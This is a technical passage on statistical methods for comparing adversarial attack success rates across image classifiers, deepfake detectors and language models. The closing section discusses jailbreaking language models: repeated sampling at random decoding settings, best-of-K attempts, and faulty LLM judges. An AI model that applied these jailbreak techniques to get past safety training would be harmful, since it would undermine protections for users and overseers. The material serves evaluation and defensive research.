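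Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, claim that adversarially trained models are better sources in general, even against undefended targets. They prepared standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. Testing all 72 models against each other would have taken 5,184 pairs, so they chose four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with both versions of each. They used 2,000 ImageNet images and one attack with a budget of 16/255. The figures below are target accuracies, so low numbers mean successful attacks. Each figure in the lower two rows is an average over 32 source-target pairs, and the top row averages the clean accuracies they list for each target.

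| Attacks built on | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Standard sources | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained sources | 13.2% | 26.6% |

For defended targets, these results agree with the other two studies but show a much larger advantage for defended sources. For undefended targets, the results conflict. Adversarially trained sources were stronger here, reducing standard targets to 26.6% accuracy compared with 32.9% for standard sources, whereas *RobustBlack* found a 35-point advantage for undefended sources.

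The larger budget may explain part of the conflict. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that at 16/255 an attack can succeed by damaging the image generally, without exploiting a weakness that the source and target share. On 500 images that all the models had classified correctly, the average ASR of a basic iterative attack transferred between four defended classifiers rose from 5.8% at 4/255 to 37.2% at 16/255.

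Some of the same study's results for undefended targets seem to support Awad and colleagues. At 16/255, the basic attack averaged 78.5% against undefended targets when built on a defended Swin-B, but only 6.2% when built on an undefended ResNet-50. These two sources also differ in architecture. A newer attack, designed to transfer well, reached 71.9% from the same undefended ResNet-50 and 95.5% from an undefended ConvNeXt-B. Defended sources are therefore not always better against undefended targets, even at the large budget.

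The strength of the defences also differs. Awad and colleagues trained their models to resist changes of only 2/255. Their four adversarially trained sources kept 7% to 14% accuracy under a white-box attack at 4/255, while the defended targets in *RobustBlack* kept 25% to 60% under AutoAttack at the same budget. A mildly defended source may have enough in common with undefended models for its attacks to work on them. None of these studies varied the budget, the strength of the defence and the attack separately, so the cause of the conflict remains unclear. The finding that attacks from defended sources work better against defended targets is much better supported, because it holds across all of these designs.

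### A ranking that depends on the pool

Suppose an analyst compares two defended variants, A and B, by averaging attack success rate (ASR) over ten sources. For simplicity, every undefended source has an ASR of 10% against A and 16% against B, and every defended source has an ASR of 40% against A and 30% against B.

| Sources in the pool | Mean transfer rate, A | Mean transfer rate, B | Looks more robust |
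|---|---|---|---|
| 10 undefended | 10.0% | 16.0% | A |
| 8 undefended, 2 defended | 16.0% | 18.8% | A |
| 5 undefended, 5 defended | 25.0% | 23.0% | B |
| 2 undefended, 8 defended | 34.0% | 27.2% | B |

Neither variant changes between the rows. If w is the share of defended sources in the pool, the averages are

A: 10 + 30w and B: 16 + 14w,

and they are equal when 16w = 6, or w = 0.375. A looks better below that share and B looks better above it. The reversal is not due to chance, because the two averages answer different questions.

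An analyst can end up with a share of defended sources above or below 37.5% by accident. In the transparency study above, 85% of the CIFAR-10 target models were defended, compared with 20% of the ImageNet ones. Someone who used every available model as a source would therefore give defended sources very different weights on the two image sets. With the rates in the example, A would win with the ImageNet mix (16.0% against B's 18.8%), and B would win with the CIFAR-10 mix (27.9% against A's 35.5%).

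The results from Awad and colleagues contain a reversal of this kind. Under attacks from standard sources, the adversarially trained targets were 15.2 points more accurate than the standard ones. Under attacks from adversarially trained sources, they were 13.4 points less accurate. The reversal occurs in seven of the eight target architectures. The exception is EfficientNetV2-L, whose adversarially trained version was less accurate than the standard one under both kinds of source. The two groups of targets tie on average when adversarially trained sources have 53% of the weight. Awad and colleagues used four sources of each kind, so their overall average is close to a tie, with the adversarially trained targets ahead by less than one point.

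Part of this reversal comes from accuracy on clean images, since the adversarially trained targets started 14 points lower. One minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy gives a rough ASR on initially correct images. By that measure, standard sources succeeded about 25% of the time against adversarially trained targets and 58% against standard ones. Adversarially trained sources succeeded about 80% and 66% of the time, respectively. The ranking still reverses, but the two groups of targets now tie when adversarially trained sources have about 71% of the weight. If the measure is the drop in accuracy, the reversal disappears, because adversarially trained sources lowered both groups' accuracy by between 51 and 52 points.

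*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* contains another reversal, among purifiers, which are defences that clean an image before it reaches the classifier. One target purifier compresses the image as a JPEG, and another, SSNI, uses a diffusion model to add noise and then remove it. Attacks built on a simple blurring filter succeeded 35.8% of the time against JPEG and 13.2% against SSNI. Attacks built on a different diffusion purifier succeeded 82.2% of the time against JPEG and 91.2% against SSNI. Both gaps are significant at the 0.1% level, however the outcomes for the two targets overlap on the 500 images. SSNI therefore looks much better than JPEG when the source pool contains simple filters, but worse when it contains diffusion purifiers. A label such as "defended" can be too broad to describe a pool, because the kind of defence also matters.

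### Choosing and reporting the pool

The analyst should fix the source pool before seeing any results. In the example, anyone who already knew the four rates could make either variant win by adding or dropping a few sources. A written rule for choosing the pool also makes it easier to spot sources that are closely related to one target. In *RobustBlack*, for instance, one attack that combined several sources became ten times as successful against the defended Swin-L when its pool included defended models. One of these was Swin-B, a smaller model with the same defence from the same developers, and part of the gain may come from how closely the two models are related.

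Each block of the matrix needs its own average, with undefended and defended sources reported separately. For A and B, readers learn more from the four numbers 10, 16, 40 and 30 than from any single average, and those who care about a different attacker can apply their own weights. The number of sources in each block does not have to match the weights. An estimate from only two defended sources is not very reliable, even if defended sources will count for only 20% of the final average. Testing five of each kind and applying the weights afterwards is safer. Comparisons matched on architecture can then help separate the effect of the defence from that of the architecture.

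If a single figure is needed, the report should state the weights and the attacker they represent. For an attacker who uses whatever standard models are available, undefended sources get 100% of the weight, and A is the better choice. An attacker who can choose freely would use defended sources, because they succeed more often against both variants. B is then the better choice, with an ASR of 30% compared with 40% for A.

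*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* derives such weights from game theory. In its model, the attacker chooses between undefended and defended sources, the defender chooses between an undefended and a defended target, and neither sees the other's choice. The error rates for one attack on ImageNet are as follows.

| Attacker's source | Undefended target | Defended target |
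|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

The attacker's best strategy is to pick the two kinds of source at random, in proportions that cause the same expected error rate whichever target the defender chooses. If q is the probability of using an undefended source, this requires

58.16q + 34.84(1 − q) = 30.01q + 36.41(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.053. The attacker should use a defended source about 95% of the time. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the answer is 100%. These weights depend on the options in the model, so they do not carry over automatically to a comparison of two defended variants. They do suggest that a pool dominated by undefended sources represents a rather careless attacker.

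These choices are still needed when transfer results are divided by white-box results. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports a normalised transfer rate, the transfer ASR divided by the target's own white-box ASR. The defended ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50 have mean transfer rates of 1.9% and 7.2% at 4/255 on the two sources they share. Normalising changes these to 13% and 22%, which shrinks a nearly fourfold difference to less than twofold. The normalised rate is useful for studying how far two models share weaknesses, but it is misleading for comparing defences because it divides out some of the robustness being compared.

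Every target should also face the same attack budget, including the size of the change, the number of steps and any queries. In the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues handled the size of the change well by randomly assigning each batch of 100 images a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. Every attack and defence faced the same batches with the same budgets. However, their scores average over the four budgets, and two defences may rank differently at small and large budgets.

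Two of the defended classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* may switch order as the perturbation budget grows. On the two sources they share, Swin-B has a lower mean transfer rate than ResNet-50 at 4/255 (5.2% against 7.1%) but a higher one at 16/255 (47.3% against 39.0%). The evidence for a reversal is weak at 4/255, where the difference is nine or ten images out of 500 per source. At 16/255, nearly all of the difference comes from one of the two sources.

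## Sixty deepfake detectors: uncertainty when each model fills many cells

If a mean transfer rate depends on the sources in the pool, its margin of error should reflect how much those sources vary. Mamede and colleagues estimated such margins for a matrix of 60 deepfake detectors, classifiers that decide whether a picture of a face is authentic or manipulated. They trained the detectors and tested attacks built on each one against all the others. None of the detectors has a defence, so the results can't show whether a defence works, but a comparison of defended variants could use the same statistical methods.

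The 60 detectors cover every combination of the options below.

| Property | Options |
|---|---|
| Backbone (the network's architecture) | ResNet34, Xception, EfficientNet-B4 (convolutional networks); DeiT-S, ViT-B/16, Swin-T (transformers) |
| Pretraining (what the network learned first) | ImageNet photographs; face recognition |
| Deepfakes in the training data | Swapped faces; reenacted faces; wholly synthetic faces; edited faces; all four types |

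Two attacks altered 2,000 manipulated images, divided equally among the four types of deepfake, so that a detector would accept them as authentic. Both had a budget of 8/255. One was a version of AutoAttack adapted to binary classifiers. The other, CW-EOT, searches for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. Each attack has its own matrix of 3,600 cells, with 60 on the diagonal and 3,540 for ordered pairs of different detectors. On the diagonal, AutoAttack succeeded 99.78% of the time and CW-EOT 99.96%, so low rates elsewhere do not mean that the attacks failed on their source detectors.

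### Why 3,540 cells are not 3,540 observations

Each detector is the source in 59 of the 3,540 cells and the target in another 59. An unusually good source raises its whole row, and an unusually vulnerable target raises its whole column. In either case, a single detector raises all 59 cells, so they are not independent evidence. Each cell shares at least one detector with 233 others.

Economists face the same problem with trade between countries. Graham (2019) points out in *Dyadic Regression* that Japan's exports to Korea probably vary with its exports to the United States, because whatever makes Japan a strong exporter affects both. Analysts who ignore this dependence usually get standard errors that are too small, and therefore too many false positives.

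A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the ASR from source s to target t is

ASR(s→t) = μ + a_s + b_t + e_st,

where μ is the overall average, a_s is the extra strength of s as a source, b_t is the extra vulnerability of t as a target, and e_st is whatever is peculiar to that pair. Let σ_a², σ_b² and σ_e² be the variances of the last three terms. In the average over all 3,540 cells, each detector's a and b still carry 1/60 of the weight, so the variance of the average is

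(σ_a² + σ_b²)/60 + σ_e²/3,540,

assuming that a detector's strength as a source is unrelated to its vulnerability as a target. An analyst who treats the cells as independent would divide all three variances by 3,540. If the three variances are equal, the matrix holds only as much information as 89 independent cells, and the analyst's standard error is 6.3 times too small. Even if source and target effects each account for just 10% of the total variance, it is still 3.5 times too small.

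Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, found the same problem in simulations with 20 to 150 units, which formed 190 to 11,175 pairs. Standard errors that ignored shared units greatly understated the true variation. A formula that accounted for shared units was reliable with roughly 50 to 100 units or more, however many pairs they formed.

### Matched contrasts

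Mamede and colleagues wanted to know whether attacks transfer better when the source and target have something in common, such as a backbone. Simply comparing the average of the cells where the two share a backbone with the average of the cells where they don't can be misleading, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. Of the nine other detectors that share a given detector's backbone, four (44%) share its pretraining and one (11%) shares its training data. Among the 50 detectors with a different backbone, the figures are 50% and 20%. The simple comparison therefore puts the shared-backbone cells at a slight disadvantage.

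A matched contrast avoids this by first sorting the cells into strata, which are groups that agree on every other relevant property. For the backbone contrast, one stratum might contain every attack from an ImageNet detector trained on swapped faces to a face-recognition detector trained on edited faces. It has 36 cells, of which six pair a backbone with itself and 30 pair two different backbones. The difference within stratum h is

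d_h = (mean ASR of the cells in h that share the property) − (mean ASR of the cells in h that do not),

and the matched contrast is the plain average over all usable strata:

Δ̂ = (1/H) × Σ d_h,

where H is the number of strata. Every stratum has the same weight, however many cells it contains.

| Property | Usable strata | Cells per stratum that share it | Cells per stratum that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
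| Backbone | 90 | 6 | 30 |
| Pretraining | 870 | 2 | 2 |
| Training data | 132 | 4 | 12 |
| Architecture family | 100 | 12 | 18 |

The backbone contrast has 100 possible strata (two pretraining regimes and five training sets for both source and target), but ten are unusable. In those ten, the source and target have the same pretraining and training data, so a pair that also shared a backbone would be a detector attacking itself. The training-data contrast leaves out the 12 detectors trained on all four types of deepfake, because their data overlap with those of all the other detectors. The architecture-family contrast tests whether attacks transfer better when both detectors are convolutional networks or both are transformers, and it leaves out pairs with the same backbone.

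Matching makes only a modest difference here because the 60 detectors form a complete grid. It matters much more for a collection of downloaded models. For example, if one developer trained every ResNet and another trained every transformer, their different training recipes could explain the entire gap between architectures.

An analyst could measure the effect of a defence by keeping the source and the target's backbone, pretraining and training data the same, then subtracting the ASR against the defended version from the ASR against the undefended one. The common-source rule is a simple form of this idea.

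### The delete-one-detector jackknife

A jackknife estimates uncertainty by leaving out one unit at a time and seeing how much the result changes. Mamede and colleagues left out one detector at a time. Each deletion removes the detector's whole row and its whole column, after which they rebuilt the strata and recalculated the contrast. The standard error is

SE = √[ ((G − 1)/G) × Σ (Δ̂₍₋g₎ − Δ̄)² ],

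where G is the number of detectors (60 for most contrasts), Δ̂₍₋g₎ is the contrast without detector g, Δ̄ is the average of the G contrasts calculated this way, and the sum runs over all the detectors. The 95% interval is Δ̂ ± 1.96 × SE.

The factor (G − 1)/G compensates for how close together the recalculated contrasts lie, since they share nearly all their data. The usual formula for the variance of an average has a smaller factor because it divides by the number of observations. When one of G independent numbers is removed, their average moves by only 1/(G − 1) of that number's distance from the original average. Putting these small shifts into the formula gives exactly the usual standard error, s/√G, where s is the standard deviation.

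Four detectors are few enough to work through by hand. In the invented matrix below, the letter in each detector's name stands for its backbone and the digit for its training data. All four have the same pretraining. Dashes mark cells that the backbone contrast can't use.

| Source | Target A1 | Target A2 | Target B1 | Target B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 30 | – | 10 |
| **A2** | 36 | – | 14 | – |
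| **B1** | – | 12 | – | 24 |
| **B2** | 6 | – | 20 | – |

There are two strata, one for each attack direction. For attacks from training set 1 to training set 2, the shared-backbone cells (30 and 24) average 27 and the others (10 and 12) average 11, a difference of 16. For attacks in the opposite direction, the averages are 28 and 10, a difference of 18. The matched contrast is the mean of the two differences, 17 points.

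| Detector left out | Stratum 1→2 | Stratum 2→1 | Contrast | Distance from 17 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 24 − 12 = 12 | 20 − 14 = 6 | 9 | −8 | 64 |
| A2 | 24 − 10 = 14 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 14 | −3 | 9 |
| B1 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 36 − 6 = 30 | 25 | 8 | 64 |
| B2 | 30 − 12 = 18 | 36 − 14 = 22 | 20 | 3 | 9 |

The four contrasts average 17 and their squared deviations from that average add up to 146, so the standard error is √(3/4 × 146) = 10.5 points. The 95% interval runs from −3.5 to 37.5, which includes zero. If the eight cells were independent, the standard error would be 3.9 and the interval would run from 9.4 to 24.6, so the same data would look like strong evidence.

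Not all of that gap comes from shared detectors. The jackknife also tends to be too cautious, because each cell drops out twice: once with its source and once with its target. In this tiny example, it would on average triple the variance even if the cells really were independent. (Four detectors are also far too few for the multiplier of 1.96.)

Double counting matters much less with 60 detectors. *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes* (2026) notes that the extra contribution becomes negligible in large samples when the effects of individual units dominate. In the model with three equal variances, double counting would raise the variance of the overall average by less than 1%.

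The theory behind the method supports it but does not quite cover this case. *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (Lin, Lunde and Sarkar, 2020) proves that a jackknife of this kind does not underestimate the variance on average. The proof covers undirected networks in which a link either exists or doesn't, whereas an ASR is a rate that depends on direction. *Rate-Agnostic Wald Inference for Dyadic Regressions* (Harrison and Jacho-Chávez, 2026) allows for direction and finds that tests using the formula above are either accurate or too cautious in large samples. It is a recent preprint about regression coefficients, and it discloses that AI agents helped to prove the results.

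### How much a shared property adds to transfer

The contrasts below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | CW-EOT minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) | −8.86 (−11.34 to −6.37) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) | 11.86 (7.03 to 16.70) |
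| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) | 15.84 (11.92 to 19.76) |
| Architecture family | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) | 3.39 (−0.34 to 7.11) |

Under both attacks, transfer is higher between detectors that share any of the four properties, and all eight contrasts remain significant after Holm's correction for the study's 19 tests. A shared backbone matters most under AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and shared training data matter most under CW-EOT.

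These effects are large enough to distort a comparison of two variants. Suppose ten of the 20 sources in a pool have the same backbone as variant P and none has the same backbone as variant Q. If the AutoAttack contrast of 22 points applied to this pool, P's mean transfer rate would be about 11 points higher than Q's even if the two were equally robust. Most published pools are not balanced, but the complete grid avoids this problem because every target has nine sources with its own backbone and 29 with its own pretraining.

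In 40 of the backbone contrast's 90 strata, the source and target have the same pretraining, so detectors with the same backbone also started from the same pretrained weights. In the other 50, they share only the architecture. Averaging the two groups separately would show how much of the 22 points comes from the architecture and how much from the shared weights.

The number of cells behind an estimate is a poor guide to its precision. Mamede and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better from detectors trained on all four types of deepfake to specialised detectors than the other way round. The comparison has 576 pairs but only 12 detectors trained on all four types. Under CW-EOT, the estimated advantage is 0.81 points, with an interval from −14.92 to 16.53.

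### Testing the difference between attacks directly

The backbone contrast is clearly larger under AutoAttack, and the pretraining and training-data contrasts are clearly larger under CW-EOT. Testing each contrast separately and comparing which ones are significant would miss these differences between the attacks, because all eight contrasts are significant.

Differing significance results can also mislead. Suppose a contrast is 5 points under one attack and 3 points under another, each with a standard error of 2. The first is significant (z = 2.5) and the second is not (z = 1.5). If the two estimates are independent, they differ by 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, so there is no good evidence that the contrast differs between the attacks.

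Mamede and colleagues therefore subtracted the AutoAttack difference from the CW-EOT difference in each stratum, averaged the results, and applied the jackknife to that average. Three of the four average differences are significant after correction. The fourth, a gap of 3.39 points for architecture family, is not.

Working with differences also accounts for both attacks involving the same detectors. The published intervals imply standard errors of 1.77 and 1.92 points for the two backbone contrasts. If the contrasts were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 2.61. It is 1.27 because leaving out a detector tends to move both contrasts in the same direction. This doesn't help for architecture family, where the standard error of the difference is 1.90, slightly more than the 1.75 that independence would give.

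The same reasoning applies to defences. Showing that defence A is better than defence B requires a test of the difference between them, even if A's improvement is significant and B's is not.

### Average transfer and the multi-source oracle

Averaged over all 59 possible sources, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%. These figures describe an attacker who picks one source at random and tries each image once. A multi-source oracle describes a much luckier attacker, who always picks a source that works if there is one. For target t, it is

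Oracle ASR(t) = (1/|C_t|) × Σ [at least one attack from the pool fools t on image i],

where C_t is the set of images that t classified correctly before the attack, the sum runs over those images, and the bracket is 1 or 0, as in the 2017 competition's scoring formula.

Mamede and colleagues used two pools of source detectors. The self-excluding oracle draws on every detector except the target. The strict oracle also excludes any source that shares the target's backbone or was trained on all the deepfakes the target was trained on. It represents an attacker who can't obtain a close copy of the target.

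| Measure (mean over the 60 targets) | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean transfer rate | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Strict oracle | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Self-excluding oracle | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

The self-excluding oracle broke at least 63.06% of images on every target, and 99.83% on the median target.

The oracle is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with the pool. With both attacks available, the self-excluding pool provides 118 altered versions of each image. An attacker who can't tell in advance which version will work has to submit them one at a time to see whether the detector accepts any. If the operator limits or monitors repeated submissions, the detector would be much safer than the oracle suggests.

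An oracle's success rate also can't fall as its pool grows, because adding a source never undoes another source's success. If sources succeeded independently, each at AutoAttack's average rate of 7.21%, five of them would break 31% of images, ten would break 53%, 30 would break 89% and 59 would break 99%. Real sources vary in strength and tend to succeed on the same images, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that an oracle can exceed 90% without any single strong source.

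Mamede and colleagues suggest that attacks from different sources succeed on different images. This is plausible, but one source closely related to the target could produce a similar result by succeeding on nearly every image. Reporting the ASR of the best single source next to the oracle would help distinguish the two explanations.

The common-source rule therefore applies to oracle rates too, but the strict oracle does not follow it. Its pool contains 30 sources for a detector trained on one type of deepfake and 40 for a detector trained on all four. The extra sources could make the more broadly trained detectors look weaker. With very large pools, the oracle also can't rank two variants if nearly every image breaks on both.

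Even under the strict oracle, half of the sources in each pool have the same pretraining as the target, and shared pretraining was the largest of the four effects under CW-EOT. This may be one reason why CW-EOT still broke 62.59% of images under the strict rule, while AutoAttack, which depends more on a shared backbone, fell to 29.71%. Excluding these sources as well would test this explanation.

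### What the intervals leave out

The jackknife treats the 60 detectors as separate units. Harrison and Jacho-Chávez state the corresponding assumption, that pairs with no unit in common are independent. This is doubtful here if the conclusion is meant to cover new architectures, because ten detectors share each backbone, and five of those ten started from the same pretrained weights. For a claim about backbones in general, the units of replication are the six backbones.

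Mamede and colleagues partly address this by leaving out every detector with a given backbone, or with a given training set, and recalculating the results. The main effects kept their signs and their order every time. An analyst could also put the six estimates from the backbone deletions into the jackknife formula with G = 6, which would probably give wider intervals. The jackknife isn't possible for pretraining, because there are only two regimes and deleting one leaves nothing to compare.

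Each detector also comes from a single training run. The average contrasts partly account for this, because random variation between runs adds to the variation between detectors that the jackknife measures. A comparison of two individual detectors does not account for it. Transfer depended heavily on initial random weights in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, so a gap between two cells could easily disappear if the detectors were retrained.

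The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution. This is probably reasonable with 60 detectors, which is within the range where the related formula from Aronow and colleagues worked well. It is less reliable for results that depend on a small group, such as the 12 detectors trained on all four types of deepfake. The intervals also treat the 2,000 images as fixed, because every deletion leaves the same images in place.

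Many of the detectors are not very accurate even before an attack. Detectors trained on a single type of deepfake had an average AUC of 93.1% on that type. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen authentic image, so guessing gives 50%. Across all 60 detectors, the average on a mixture of types was only 75.3%. Three quarters of the images used to attack a specialised detector were of types missing from its training data. It may have classified some of these correctly by a narrow margin, and an oracle with 118 attempts per image is likely to get those misclassified. Testing the same images with 118 random changes of the same size would show how much this matters.

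The ASR here counts only fakes that pass as authentic. A detector that labelled every image as fake would score 0%, and one biased towards that label would look more robust than it is. Mamede and colleagues limited this problem by setting each detector's threshold to balance its accuracy on real and fake images. Comparisons of defended detectors need the same step, because a defence could otherwise appear to work simply by making the detector label more images as fake.

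### Adversarially trained detectors

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, did test a defence. They trained five detectors with different designs on one dataset, FaceForensics++, and then retrained each with 11 kinds of adversarial training. They tested every version against three attacks with a budget of 9/255, using images from FaceForensics++ and a second dataset, Celeb-DF. The table gives ASRs for some versions, in percent, averaged over detectors and attacks.

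| Adversarial training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other designs | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, an iterative attack | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| All three attacks, built on the detector's own design | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three attacks, built on all five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
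| FPBA, an attack made for deepfake detectors, built on several designs | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |

Adversarial training helped a lot on FaceForensics++, but on Celeb-DF it gave small gains at best and often made results worse. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned to recognise the particular traces left by the training attacks.

All the attacks came from the five undefended detectors. Serrano and colleagues describe the same-design results as white-box, but the attacks on each defended detector came from the undefended version of the same design. An attacker with access to the defended detector would probably do much better than 1.1%. As with the image classifiers, using only undefended sources may make a defence look stronger than it is.

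The reported mitigation rate, the relative fall in attack success rate (ASR) after adversarial training, is unreliable for versions trained on a single attack. For the version trained on PGD, with the same design on Celeb-DF, the reported rate is 10.3%. That figure compares the ASR for PGD alone before training (65.1%) with the average over three attacks after training (58.4%). The three-attack average before training was 53.0%, so the average ASR rose by about 10% in relative terms.

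The table gives averages without intervals or tests, but the appendix has enough per-detector results to compare two of the defences. Against attacks from the undefended twin, training on the detector's own design gave a lower ASR than training on all five designs for every detector, by 3.9, 2.2, 4.7, 8.4 and 1.2 points. The average gap is 4.1 points, with a jackknife standard error of 1.25. With only five detectors, the multiplier for the 95% interval should come from the t distribution, which allows for small samples. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78 and gives an interval of 0.6 to 7.5 points. A test that used only the direction of the gaps could not reach significance with five detectors, just as the exact McNemar test can't with five discordant cases.

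The ranking reverses against attacks from other designs, where the ASR is 20.1% for training on the detector's own design and 6.2% for training on all five. The published figures don't include this result for each detector, so readers can't calculate an interval for the larger of the two gaps.

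## Success rates that cannot be compared: differing definitions and judges

The intervals and tests described so far account for chance in the choice of images, prompts or detectors, but they assume that every cell of the matrix measures the same thing, and does so correctly. An image classifier's errors are easy to recognise because its label is either right or wrong. For a language model, researchers must decide how many attempts to allow an attack and which answers count as harmful, and different decisions can produce very different ASRs for the same model.

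*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many published comparisons of ASRs are unsound for these reasons. Most of its examples concern jailbreaking, which uses altered prompts or settings to get a language model to comply with a harmful request.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among similar patients elsewhere. A threat model defines that probability by specifying exactly which responses count as harmful, which requests attackers are likely to make, and what access and resources they have. In a transfer attack matrix, the threat model includes the source pool. The probability also depends on the ASR's denominator and on how researchers combine several attempts at the same request.

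Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. For example, it would not make sense to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its underlying probability. The prompts must therefore represent the attackers' requests, and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded) must apply the stated criteria correctly.

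More data reduces sampling error but not bias. An ASR of 20% has a standard error of 4 points with 100 prompts and 0.4 points with 10,000. If the judge overstates the rate by 5 points at both sample sizes, the larger study only gives a narrower confidence interval around the wrong value.

### Counting several attempts

One of their examples is a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023) of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The newer attack, which varies the model's text-generation settings, scored 89%. An established attack, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, scored 31%. However, the established attack had one chance per request, while the newer attack had 392 (eight responses at each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising of these for the judge.

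If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A 5% chance of success per try becomes 40% over ten tries, and a 1% chance becomes 98% over 392. We therefore can't tell from the two published rates which attack is better. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving the established attack 392 tries, using the strings it produces during optimisation.

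To find out how much the settings mattered, they repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, taking 49 responses to each prompt at each of the 49 settings. For the 13B model, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the text is). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it slightly above zero on others, and a small chance on each try can become a large one over 49 tries. They conclude that the higher rates came from combining random settings with many tries. This is less clear for the 7B model, whose single-response rate also rose with temperature.

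Repeated tries can even rival purpose-built attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests from a study by Chu and colleagues (2024) to the 7B model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 attacks, which had about 50 tries. (The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable.)

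Giving every variant the same number of tries makes their success rates comparable, but the ranking can still depend on that number. Suppose variant X always complies with 20 of 100 prompts and never with the other 80, while variant Y has a 5% chance of complying with any prompt on each try. With one try per prompt, the ASR is 20% for X and 5% for Y. With ten, it is still 20% for X but about 40% for Y. Y's ASR passes X's at the fifth try, so the threat model must include the number of tries a realistic attacker would get.

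Researchers can also count attempts unevenly by accident when they build a transfer attack matrix. If an attacker tries many prompts on the source model, keeps one that works and runs it once on each target, the diagonal shows the best of many tries, while the other cells show single tries.

### Requests that are not harmful

The prompts can also fail to match the threat model. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two.

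Harmless prompts in a test set make variants that refuse too much look more robust. If 30 of 100 prompts are harmless, a variant that answers those 30 and refuses every harmful one has an attack success rate of 30%. A variant that refuses everything scores 0%, although both resist every real attack.

### How a faulty judge creates a difference

Most large evaluations use another language model as the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it marks as harmful, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. On average,

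observed ASR = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose variants A and B both have a true ASR of 10%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% for both. The judge's false-positive rate is 5% on A's responses but 15% on B's, perhaps because B refuses in an unusual style. The observed ASRs are then 9% + 4.5% = 13.5% for A and 9% + 13.5% = 22.5% for B, a 9-point gap due entirely to the difference in false-positive rates.

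The table applies the two-proportion test to these observed rates.

| Prompts per variant | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.10 |
| 520 | 3.78 | 0.0002 |
| 2,000 | 7.41 | below 0.000001 |

Using more prompts makes the false gap more significant. Corrections for multiple testing don't remove it either, because they guard against gaps that arise by chance, and this one would reappear in every repeat of the study. With 520 prompts, the p-value is still about 0.016 after being multiplied by 100, a simple correction for 100 tests.

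A judge can distort the comparison between two systems even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The observed ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes on the second system are mostly false positives.

Repeated tries make false positives worse. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have an observed ASR of about 40% over ten tries.

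### Judge errors that differ between models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses from four language models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' accuracy depended on the model under attack. For unaltered requests, the accuracy of one widely used judge ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from a 27B version of Gemma.

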